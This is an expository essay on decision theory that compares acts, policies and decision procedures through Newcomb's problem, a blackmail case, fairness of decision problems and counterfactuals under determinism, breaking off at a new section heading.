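# Choosing policies rationally when an agent's decisions are deterministic outputs

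## Acts, policies and decisions that are already determined

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. When others can predict an agent's choices, the plan that has the best results for the agent overall can require an act that leaves it worse off in a particular case than another available act would. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should then follow the plan or choose the act that is better in that case.

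*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the conflict with a case of blackmail. A trading program has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher can use its source code to predict exactly how it will respond to a threat. The researcher writes a virus that will crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million, unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the program would pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the program less than refusing, but if the program were built to refuse, the researcher would not release the virus.

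### Acts, policies and decision functions

An *act* is what an agent does on one occasion, such as when a program sends or keeps the money today. A *policy* is a function that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face or observation it might make. Two policies matter in the blackmail case.

| Policy | Act if the demand arrives | Act if no demand arrives | What the researcher does | Loss |
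|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Pay | Trade as usual | Releases the virus | $100 million |
| Refuser | Refuse | Trade as usual | Holds the virus back | None |

The refuser's policy specifies an act for a situation that the policy itself prevents, and specifying that act saves the money even though it is never carried out. The table is short because the program has a real choice in only one of its two situations. An agent with two available acts in each of ten situations would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies to compare.

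An agent's policy comes from its *decision function*, the rule, viewed as a mathematical function, that turns the agent's beliefs, goals and inputs into an act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it as a collection of rules and methods for getting from beliefs and goals to an action. The function's *output* is its value for a particular input. This is different from the act, though the two are easy to confuse. "Refuse" is an output, just as 7336 is the value of 6288 + 1048, while the act is an event in which one particular machine doesn't send money.

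Barnett points out in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that a decision function becomes a policy when an agent's beliefs and goals stay fixed and only the situation varies. Two agents can therefore share a decision function but have different policies because their goals differ.

### Expected utility, before and after an observation

*Utility* is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by Schwarz, considers a student who can either study for an exam or have fun. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has not; failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. She puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and 20%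 if she doesn't.

- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

A student should study for her exam because studying raises her chance of passing. It would be a mistake to reason that she is better off not having studied whether she is going to pass or fail, and so shouldn't study. Each side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem, described below, accuses the other of a similar mistake.

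An agent can do such sums at two different moments. After an observation, it uses probabilities that take account of what it has seen, and it compares the acts open to it there. Before the observation, it uses its *prior* probabilities, the ones it held before seeing anything, and it can compare whole policies. In the simplest case the value of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(x under π) × V(π(x), x)

where x runs over the possible observations, π(x) is the act that the policy assigns to x, and V is the expected utility of doing that act having observed x.

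Usually it makes no difference whether an agent chooses a policy in advance or chooses each act when the time comes. A walker who decides on Sunday to carry an umbrella whenever rain is forecast carries it on the same days as one who waits for each forecast before deciding. The forecast doesn't depend on the walker's policy, so the probabilities P(x) are the same under every policy, and the agent can pick the best act for each x separately. In the blackmail case, P(x) does depend on the policy, because a demand arrives with probability 1 under the paying policy and 0 under the refusing one. An agent that judges early compares losing $100 million with losing nothing and chooses the refusing policy. An agent that judges late, when the virus is already out, compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million and pays. According to updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent should stand by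 the early judgement.

### What it means for a decision to be determined

The researcher could rely on a forecast because the program's code settled what it would do. *Determinism* is the much broader thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this in terms of logical entailment. A complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws, entails a complete description at every later time. There is no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could find out. Determinism differs from fatalism, the belief that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. In a deterministic world, the student's exam result may well depend on whether she studies, even though the past and the laws also fix whether she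 studies.

Most arguments about policies don't require all of physics to be deterministic. They require only that an agent's make-up and inputs fix its decision, as they do for a program that uses no random numbers and runs on hardware that works correctly. Compatibilists hold that a choice fixed by the past can also be free, but that is a separate question.

*Naturalism* here is the demand that a theory of choice treat the agent as part of the physical world and subject to its laws. Some classical theory fails to meet it. In the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, the "states of the world" cover only matters outside the agent's control, and acts are separate from them, so the agent cannot assign a probability to "I will do this". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, criticizes Savage for this and prefers a framework, due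 to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which claims about the agent's own acts are among the claims it can believe or doubt. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) objects more broadly to models in which an agent acts on its environment from outside. A real agent has to reason about itself as a physical system made of parts. Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* looks for the conditions under which an agent who sees herself that way can still regard herself as in control of anything.

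People often slide from "determined" to "predictable", and from there to "computed somewhere else as well". The three can come apart.

A decision can be determined even if nobody could predict it. Hoefer reports that mathematical work over the last two centuries showed that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's future. Chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones, can prevent forecasts of even a small part of it. Prediction can also succeed if determinism is false, because a statistical pattern can be enough. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a forecaster who sorts people into categories, such as graduate students in philosophy, and predicts that each person will choose what most members of their category have chosen before.

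A different case arises when the same computation runs in more than one place. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 when given 6288 + 1048, though neither has predicted the other and no signal has passed between them. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that someone who has read one display can still be fairly sure what the other shows, allowing for the occasional hardware fault. The same is true of two copies of a program that receive the same input. A predictor who runs a copy of an agent to forecast its behavior is running the agent's computation in a second place. Neal's forecaster is not, because looking up what philosophy students usually do involves none of the student's own reasoning.

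### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960, and Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time puts the million in the opaque box if she expects one-boxing and leaves it empty if she expects two-boxing. Nothing can change the contents of the boxes after that.

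| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. If utility is proportional to money, the calculations are as follows:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
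- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box, because the expected payoff is much higher. The agent would do the same even if the predictor were only slightly better than a coin flip. With accuracy R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, and Neal calculates that one-boxing is worth more whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

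Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The choice comes after the prediction and has no effect on it, so the agent should assign the same probability, p, to the box being full whichever act it is considering. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing *dominates*, meaning that it does better in every column of the table, and the difference is $1,000 whatever the value of p. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, contrasts efficacy with auspiciousness: taking one box is a sign of a million dollars but does nothing to produce it.

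Schwarz sharpens the causal argument. Suppose that a friend of the agent helped fill the boxes, knows what is inside, and will signal which choice would earn more. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so the argument concludes that the agent should take both boxes without waiting for the signal. One-boxers reply that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand.

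The conflict depends on details that are easy to get wrong. The agent must have time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might influence the forecast. Neal adds that the agent's knowledge about itself must not change how accurate it should expect the prediction to be, given a particular choice. He criticises a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger for breaking this condition. Its contestant studies philosophy, and the predictor has asked her about nothing else. She knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. Her choice is then little evidence of what the box contains, and EDT no longer gives her a reason to take only one box.

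Neal notes that fifty-seven years of argument about Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. He thinks the right choice also depends on how the predictor works. If the prediction is based only on categories the agent falls into, he thinks the agent should take both boxes. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and if the simulation is conscious, whoever is deciding can't tell whether they are the person or the simulation. Choosing one box in the simulation would cause the predictor to fill it, so in that case he thinks CDT recommends taking one box.

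The dominance argument for two-boxing no longer applies if the agent can settle its conduct before the predictor examines it. Suppose a follower of CDT is offered a *precommitment* to one-boxing, a step taken in advance that binds it to a later act. Accepting would help cause the prediction, so the expected payoff under CDT is $990,000 for accepting and $11,000 for remaining a two-boxer, the same figures that EDT gives. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a CDT agent would eagerly accept the offer. Weirich explains that a causal decision theorist can agree and still defend two-boxing, because it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though the act of taking one box remains irrational when the time comes.

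### How policies entered the debate

Others doubted that evaluating individual acts was enough. Beginning in the 1980s, David Gauthier argued that conduct should be judged by the general policy behind it, and Barnett counts Edward McClennen's 1990 work as an early account of this kind. In 2006, Gary Drescher posed a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the cost of the losing act. He also coined the term "subjunctive dependence" for a link between choice and outcome that need not be causal. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, and Christopher Meacham published a similar procedure the following year.

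At about the same time, a separate idea emerged that an agent considering a different choice should suppose that its decision algorithm gives a different output wherever it runs, rather than that one body moves differently. Soares and Fallenstein credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wolfgang Spohn with reaching this idea independently. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later built it into functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results wherever that function is computed or modelled. Their paper ranks acts, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranks policies, and that the two versions differ only in certain problems with several agents.

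## What to compare: acts, policies or whole decision procedures

An agent has to settle what its options are before it can calculate which is best. In Newcomb's problem, an option could be taking one box today or being an agent who takes one box. Barnett points out that rival decision theories all involve maximizing expected utility. They differ in what the agent should treat as changing with the option and what it should hold fixed. Much of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is between people who vary different things when they compare options.

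### Newcomb's problem, worked twice

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, uses the philosopher James Joyce's version of the problem, which makes the causal facts obvious. On Friday, a rich psychologist forecasts how an agent will respond to an offer of $1,000. If he expects her to refuse, he pays $1,000,000 into her account, and if he expects her to accept, he pays in nothing. On Monday, he stops her on her way to the bank and makes the offer. Refusing corresponds to taking one box and accepting to taking both.

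If only her act on Monday varies, Friday's forecast stays the same and so does the account balance, so accepting leaves her $1,000 better off whatever the balance is. If her decision procedure is changed on Thursday instead, the psychologist examines the agent that results, and he is right 99% of the time.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Refuse (one box) | Accept (both boxes) | Better option |
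|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on Monday | Forecast that she will refuse | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Accept, by $1,000 |
| Act on Monday | Forecast that she will accept | $0 | $1,000 | Accept, by $1,000 |
| Procedure on Thursday | The psychologist's method | $990,000 on average | $11,000 on average | Refuse, by $979,000 |

The best option changes when we compare procedures instead of acts, even though all the sums are correct, because the money in the account depends on the procedure but stays fixed when only the act varies.

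A follower of EDT also refuses the $1,000, but she does so by comparing acts. Greene describes her comparison as an experiment that doesn't control for the prediction, so it measures a correlation rather than an effect. Suppose the psychologist tells her on Monday whether the million is in the account. Her act is then no longer evidence about anything she doesn't know, so under EDT she should accept, as she should under CDT. The comparison of procedures on Thursday still favors refusing, because the psychologist can predict what she will do once he has told her.

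That variant also shows how policies differ from procedures. A policy for it has two entries, one for hearing that the money is there and one for hearing that it isn't. EDT and CDT are procedures, which generate a policy for every problem the agent might meet. Two procedures can generate the same policy in one problem and different policies in another. Agents who follow EDT get rich in the original Newcomb's problem but, as Greene notes, end up poor when they can see the money, so success in one problem is weak evidence for a whole procedure.

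### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis answered for the two-boxers in a short 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* He wrote that they never had a choice about having a million, because their box was already empty when they chose. The predictor had reserved the riches for people who would choose irrationally. Lewis took from Allan Gibbard and William Harper the moral that if someone is very good at predicting behavior and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. He preferred to say "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the irrational act had produced the money.

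Lewis did not think that this refuted the one-boxers. To test whether they had to accept the moral too, he imagined a predictor who instead promises the million to anyone who makes the choice that is irrational under EDT, whichever that is. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is the better act under EDT when it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001.

- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor fills the box for one-boxers. Taking one box is then excellent evidence of a million, and so it is rational under EDT after all.
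- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor fills the box for two-boxers, and two-boxing becomes rational.
- If the two choices tie, the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, and there is no tie.

Every case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor could exist. An agent who follows EDT and knows what the predictor rewards can never expect to lose out by being rational. One-boxers and two-boxers can go on disagreeing about whether the two-boxers' poverty proves anything, which Lewis called a standoff.

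In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow extends the dispute by asking whose riches it is fair to compare. He imagines a dialogue between two game-show contestants, Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Chloe complains that Erica had more money in front of her. She also cites Fred, who in an earlier game could see a million in one transparent box and $1,000 in the other. Fred took only the million and still went home richer than either of them. Erica thinks Fred was foolish to leave the $1,000, so she can't hold that the richer player always chose better. She replies that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one. With their 90% reliable predictor, a one-boxer would average $900,000 over many plays and a two-boxer $101,000.

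Chloe wants to compare the two acts over the same series of boxes. In the series that a two-boxer should expect, the million is there 10% of the time, so two-boxing averages $101,000 and one-boxing would average $100,000. In the series that a one-boxer should expect, the averages are $901,000 for two-boxing and $900,000 for one-boxing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in both series. But Chloe has equalized the opportunities by holding the predictions fixed, which a one-boxer refuses to do. Her idea of a fair comparison can't settle what should be held fixed, because it already depends on an answer to that question.

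Her rule has its own problem. In another game, the predictor leaves $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the contestant not to choose, and she is right 80% of the time. Someone who always picks the black door averages $20, but the white door would have averaged $80 over the same series. The same holds with the colors reversed, so both choices violate the rule. Chloe responds by evaluating strategies, which may pick each door with some probability, and finds that only an even split passes her test. Erica objects that a good enough predictor might foresee which door the contestant's internal coin toss will select. Chloe ends up with a new causal theory on which the mark of rationality is how much wealth a chooser creates over the long run, not how much she has. By then she no longer judges acts one at a time, although she still defends two-boxing.

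### When a decision problem is fair

A blunter reply to the taunt is that Newcomb's predictor punishes rational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that anyone can invent a problem that makes a bad theory look good. Under "alphabetical decision theory", an agent picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor paid people for following this theory and fined everyone else, its followers would do very well, but that would be no reason to adopt the theory.

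Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's problem works like this. The predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whether that person follows EDT, follows FDT or dislikes carrying two boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Payoffs may depend on the agent's choice or an accurate forecast of it, but not on how the agent reaches that choice.

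Greene makes nearly the same distinction. If someone poisons every patient who receives a flu drug and nobody who receives the placebo, the trial gives no evidence about the drug. Greene thinks the same is true of CDT when a demon kills its followers. He also denies that Newcomb's predictor rewards people *for* irrationality. The predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, and a game that rewarded irrationality itself would be a different game. He concludes that anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents end up poorer in some cases. This seems right. Two-boxers can still say that the predictor rewards people who do something irrational, but that assumes one-boxing is irrational, which one-boxers deny.

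In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares point out one gap in the definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent who follows FDT and fines anyone who acts as the copy does. The fine depends only on the act, yet the original can never avoid it, while followers of other theories sometimes can. They regard this as unfair and would prefer to test each rival against a copy of itself, but they don't know how to construct the equivalent problem for each theory in general. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that claiming FDT does best in fair problems is a weak argument if nobody can say which problems are fair.

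Neal's forecaster judges people by category, so a philosophy student who would take only one box may find it empty because of her classmates' habits. Her payoff depends on something besides her own choice, so this version of Newcomb's problem is unfair by the definition.

A better definition of fairness would help to decide which problems can serve as tests, but it would not settle whether those problems test acts, policies or whole decision procedures. Someone can agree that Newcomb's problem is fair and still maintain that a theory of rationality should judge acts.

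### Experiments on decision theories

Greene wants to study decision theories the way pharmacologists study drugs. An experimenter changes one thing, the independent variable, and records the effect on another, the dependent variable. In decision theory the dependent variable is how well the agent achieves her aims. The independent variable can be either her act or her decision theory, and Greene thinks that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem usually differ over which of these to vary, not over how to define expected utility. A one-boxer can reason causally throughout, because the agent adopts her decision theory before the forecast is made, so the theory can be one of the forecast's causes.

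In Nozick's original thought experiment, the agent is extremely confident in the predictor, but her confidence doesn't imply anything about what anyone actually earns. Greene therefore describes a case in which the real chances match her beliefs. He also assumes that she can calculate without limit and that nobody rewards or punishes her for the theory she holds. Under these assumptions, one can calculate the average result for each act or theory.

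In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading of EDT, she should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. But neither her act nor her decision theory affects whether she has it, so an experiment on either would find that smokers end up $1,000 better off. Comparing acts and comparing decision theories give different answers only when something in the world responds to how the agent decides.

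Philosophers classify Newcomb-like problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that links acts to states of the world. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion have matching payoffs but different causal structures. Decision theories can be classified by where in that structure the agent should imagine a change. Under CDT the agent imagines a change in the act, but the change could instead be in an earlier event, such as forming a plan or acquiring a disposition. If the agent imagines a change in an algorithm's output, that change is in some sense logically impossible, because logic determines the output. Some theories count more than one place for the change as relevant, which suggests that there are several notions of rationality that can conflict.

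Comparing theories can also give an answer when comparing acts does not. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits in the predicted city. Whichever city the man leans towards, the other looks safer. Suppose he can pay $1 to decide by a coin toss that Death cannot predict. About half the people who buy the toss survive, and nearly everyone else dies. Greene infers that a good decision theory should recommend buying the toss, though he finds it less clear that buying it is the act with the best effects.

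An experiment on theories has to begin at some particular time, and earlier proposals have struggled with this.

- David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if following it was the best option at some earlier time, but he didn't say which time. Before the forecast the best plan is to take one box, and after it the best plan is to take both.
- Edward McClennen tied the judgement to the moment when the agent actually makes a resolution. Someone who hears about the predictor only when the boxes are in front of her has resolved nothing, so she takes both.
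- Christopher Meacham asked what the agent would have bound herself to do given her initial probabilities, before she had any evidence at all. On a causal reading, the answer depends on how likely she then thought it that the forecast had already happened, and Greene doubts that there is any definite figure.

If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no policy or decision procedure she adopts can have influenced it. Greene says an experiment that let the forecast vary would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. He suggests that functional decision theory (FDT) might avoid this timing problem, because it concerns the output of a function, not an event at a particular time. He also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

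### The decision theory as a variable in a causal model

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses a similar idea in equations. His model of Newcomb's problem has separate variables for the agent's decision theory, her beliefs about how the world works, her act, the prediction, her payoff, and background facts that the predictor can use, such as age and education. The decision theory influences the act and may also influence the prediction, for instance because followers of different theories move their eyes differently. The act can't influence the prediction because it comes later.

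Sjölander takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through schooling. He scores a theory *d* by E(U(*d*)), the average utility that would result if everyone followed *d*. He argues that the usual formulas for EDT and CDT can't provide this score because they rate acts.

He adds a competitor, personal decision theory (PDT), under which each agent maximizes her own utility. On his definitions, followers of EDT and CDT maximize an average over the population. He then makes two assumptions. Followers of each theory have correct beliefs about the quantities that the theory tells them to consider, and a decision theory affects utility only by way of the act. Three results follow:

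- All followers of EDT choose the same act as one another, and so do all followers of CDT.
- CDT scores at least as well as any theory under which everyone does the same thing, and therefore at least as well as EDT.
- PDT scores at least as well as every other theory.

For example, suppose that 60% of people get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from not smoking, and the other 40% get the reverse. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, each person does what is better for her, and the average utility is 1. PDT's advantage comes from a very strong version of the first assumption, since its followers must know exactly how each act would turn out for them.

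Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because a decision theory can influence the prediction and thereby the money. Call the small prize *x* and the large prize *z*. Followers of CDT and PDT take both boxes, and followers of EDT take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The scores are

E(U(CDT)) = *x* + *z*(1 − *p* under CDT)

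E(U(EDT)) = *z*(1 − *p* under EDT)

Let Δ be the amount by which *p* is higher under CDT than under EDT. Subtracting one line from the other shows that CDT scores higher exactly when Δ is less than *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the decision theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT scores $999,000 higher. If the predictor uses only facts that the decision theory doesn't affect, such as age, Δ is 0 and CDT scores $1,000 higher.

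We can't infer Δ from a predictor's track record. If older people happened to take one box and younger people both, forecasts based on age could be highly accurate for the current population, but those forecasts wouldn't change if a school taught everyone to decide differently. The case for one-boxing as a procedure therefore depends on the prediction changing with the procedure, which 99% accuracy alone doesn't establish. Sjölander also assumes that two theories which recommend the same act to everyone lead to the same probability of each forecast. This is close to a mathematical version of Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness condition.

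A *stochastic* theory, under which the agent leaves her act partly to chance, can sometimes do better than both. Suppose that agents take both boxes with probability *r*, and that *q*(*r*) is the resulting probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The average payoff is

*x r* + *z*(1 − *q*(*r*))

If *q* always rises with *r* at a rate below *x*/*z*, it is best always to take both boxes. If the rate is always above *x*/*z*, it is best always to take one. If the rate equals *x*/*z* at some intermediate value of *r*, Sjölander identifies that value as the best mixture. But it is a maximum only if *q* is getting steeper there; if *q* is flattening out, it is a minimum.

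The possible gain is easier to see with a cruder predictor, who fills the opaque box whenever one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. An agent who takes both boxes 49% of the time then always finds the million and averages $1,000,490, which is $490 more than a strict one-boxer gets. If the predictor instead matched the agent's probabilities, forecasting two-boxing 49% of the time, the same mixture would average only $510,490.

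### Criteria of rightness and decision procedures

Sjölander's policy-maker wants to know which theory people should follow. Which acts are rational is a separate question, and MacAskill thinks the case for FDT conflates the two. He uses distinctions from moral philosophy to separate them. An *evaluative focal point* is whatever a theory evaluates, which might be acts, characters, motives, dispositions or sets of rules. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, evaluates sets of rules by their consequences, and acts are right if they conform to the best set, so a right act may have worse consequences than some alternative. Theories that assess policies by expected utility, and acts by whether they fit the best policy, have the same structure.

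A *criterion of rightness* is a standard for judging what someone did, while a *decision procedure* is a method for working out what to do. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would do badly against one who followed rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early.

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the claim that FDT gets the most utility. MacAskill finds that they use this claim to mean different things. Sometimes it is about how much utility agents who follow FDT will get, sometimes about the average if one problem came up repeatedly, and sometimes about expected utility at an unspecified moment. Elsewhere it covers only fair problems, or counts what the agent would have received in other possible worlds. He thinks they most often mean that an agent who ran FDT would do best over her lifetime. On that reading,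 FDT is a proposal about decision procedures, while CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, so he finds it odd to treat the three as rivals.

He adds that the best procedure depends on the world an agent lives in. He wouldn't want his child to follow FDT in a place where people burned FDT's followers at the stake. People also wouldn't do well by running CDT, EDT or FDT in full at every moment, since the calculations are far too long for a human brain.

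The charge of ambiguity is fair. The points about burning and calculation are less damaging, because Greene's idealized experiments exclude both, but the experiments then no longer identify the procedure that a real person should use. Barnett separates the questions in a similar way. Someone deciding which theory to program into an AI system can dismiss a problem because the system will never encounter it, but someone looking for the ideal theory of rationality can't dismiss it for that reason.

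In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski gives a precise definition of "getting the most utility" for UDT: having the highest expected utility according to the problem's prior probabilities. He says that this is well defined for single-player games, but that difficulties remain with several players or with logical uncertainty. The definition resolves the complaint about ambiguity, but someone who understands it can still doubt that an agent should go by her prior once she has more evidence.

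MacAskill himself suggests applying CDT to every focal point separately. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He says defecting is the right act, provided the other player would spend the money at stake badly. But the right sort of person to be may still be one who cooperates, for instance if other people can tell what sort of person she is. The drawback, which Weirich described for one-boxing, is that a rational disposition will sometimes produce an irrational act.

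### Whether comparing policies changes the problem

Two-boxers often object that bringing in policies changes the subject, and they are partly right. Greene reports Meacham's observation that a decision problem is defined partly by the acts available in it. An agent who can sign a binding contract before the forecast faces a different problem from one who can't, so precommitment offers can't show what an agent without such an offer should do.

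Comparing policies doesn't add a contract, however, because the agent has the same acts open to her in each situation as before. The comparison can matter even when nobody is predicting anything. Greene mentions Satan's Apple, a case with infinitely many decisions in which each step towards disaster is the best act available at the time. Some philosophers say that the agent suffers only because she can't bind herself. Greene replies that anyone who cares only about the effects of acts should accept that such agents end up badly off.

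The objection is stronger when the agent has already seen something. In MacAskill's Bomb case, the agent knows before choosing that a box holds a bomb. Demski concedes that a follower of UDT could be said to change the problem by evaluating it from the prior, before anyone knew about the bomb. He defends this approach by requiring whoever states a decision problem to have a definite way of getting agents into it, which he calls the *construction*. The construction fixes the probabilities of everything the agent might have seen, and Demski judges agents by how well they do across all these possibilities.

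His requirement is useful in the blackmail case, where the researcher never releases the virus against a program that would refuse. If someone starts the story with the virus already loose and asks how such a program should respond, they are describing a situation that the construction never produces for that program. The construction also affects whether the case is fair. What happens to the program when no demand arrives depends on what it would do if one did, so "the problem at hand" must mean the whole game if the outcome is to depend on nothing else.

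But the requirement doesn't force anyone to assess acts from the prior. An imperfect predictor can send a demand to an agent who will refuse it, and the agent then knows which part of the construction she is in. A defender of CDT can accept the whole history and still ask which act is best from that point.

### How a confusion of levels shows itself

A typical sign of confusing acts with policies is a word that changes meaning partway through an argument. The argument "One-boxers get rich, so she would get rich by taking one box" starts with people whom the predictor expected to take one box and ends with a single act. If her box is empty, taking only that box gets her nothing. The opposite mistake is to argue that it is better to be a two-boxer because two-boxing earns an extra $1,000 whatever is in the box. That premise holds the contents of the box fixed, but when the prediction responds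 to how people decide, two-boxers and one-boxers usually find different contents.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a subtler move of this kind. They observe that a parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and they think it would be strange if a different theory of rationality were correct. The parent is judging a procedure that the daughter will use throughout her life. To draw a conclusion about her acts, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that an act is rational whenever the best procedure produces it, which two-boxers reject.

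Critics of policies can also err by overlooking policies that depend on what the agent learns. MacAskill considers someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both kinds and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that avocado is the best choice by her prior, though it would be silly to order it. Suppose she originally thought it 70% likely that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0. By her prior, always ordering avocado is worth 0.7 and always ordering hummus is worth 0.3, but ordering whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 1. Demski replies that UDT tells her to follow this last policy, which means ordering the hummus.

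## What depends on a choice that the past and the laws already fix

An agent who compares options, whether they are acts or policies, has to work out what would happen under options she won't take. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature rule out every option but one. Four claims about such an agent are each hard to deny:

- The past is outside her control.
- The laws of nature are outside her control.
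- The past and the laws together entail what she does.
- What she does is within her control.

Together they seem inconsistent. If the past and the laws would be the same whatever she chose, and they entail that she studies for her exam, then she would study whatever she chose.

"Control" is a slippery word, and Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, states the problem without it. He uses *counterfactuals*, which are conditionals about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that determinism is true, that nothing ever violates a law, and that an agent takes option *a*. Gallow finds each of these claims plausible:

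1. If she hadn't taken *a*, nothing would have violated a law of nature.
2. If she hadn't taken *a*, the universe would still have begun in the same way.
3. If she hadn't taken *a*, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been true, then anything they jointly entail would have been true as well.

Suppose it rained last Tuesday. The beginning of the universe and the laws jointly entail that it did, so by claims 1, 2 and 4 it would still have rained. The same reasoning applies to every other truth, including that she took *a*, so nothing would have been different. This contradicts claim 3.

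Giving up claim 3 is a desperate option, because nothing would then depend on what the agent chooses and, as Gallow points out, all her options would have the same utility under causal decision theory (CDT). Standard theories of counterfactuals include claim 4, so their defenders have to give up claim 1 or claim 2.

### A small miracle or a different past

Lewis gave up the claim about the laws. On his account, "if she did A, C would happen" is true when C happens in the closest worlds where she does A, meaning those most like ours. For everyday acts, these worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the act, when a *small miracle* occurs, an event that violates our laws. Arif Ahmed illustrates this in *Causal Decision Theory is false* with Richard Nixon, who has not pressed the button on his washing machine. In the closest worlds where he presses it, a neuron fires in his brain that didn't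 fire in our world, and everything afterwards follows our laws. If his clothes are ready an hour later in those worlds, then they would have been ready had he pressed the button.

Cian Dorr gives up the claim about the past instead. He thinks our laws hold without exception in the closest worlds, so the past must differ all the way back to the beginning. The differences are microscopic, such as in the exact arrangement of atoms, and large-scale history stays much the same. Philosophers call counterfactuals like these *backtracking*, because a difference now implies differences at earlier times.

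Both accounts have odd consequences. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, repeats a case that Dorr uses against miracles, in which Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. The other account implies that if someone had dropped a cup, the early universe would have been different, which also sounds wrong. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, report Dorr's reply that people spend their lives trying to discover the laws but rarely try to discover the highly specific facts that would have been different.

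Both accounts imply that Nixon should press the button if he wants clean clothes. The choice between them matters when an agent's payoff depends directly on the past or the laws.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

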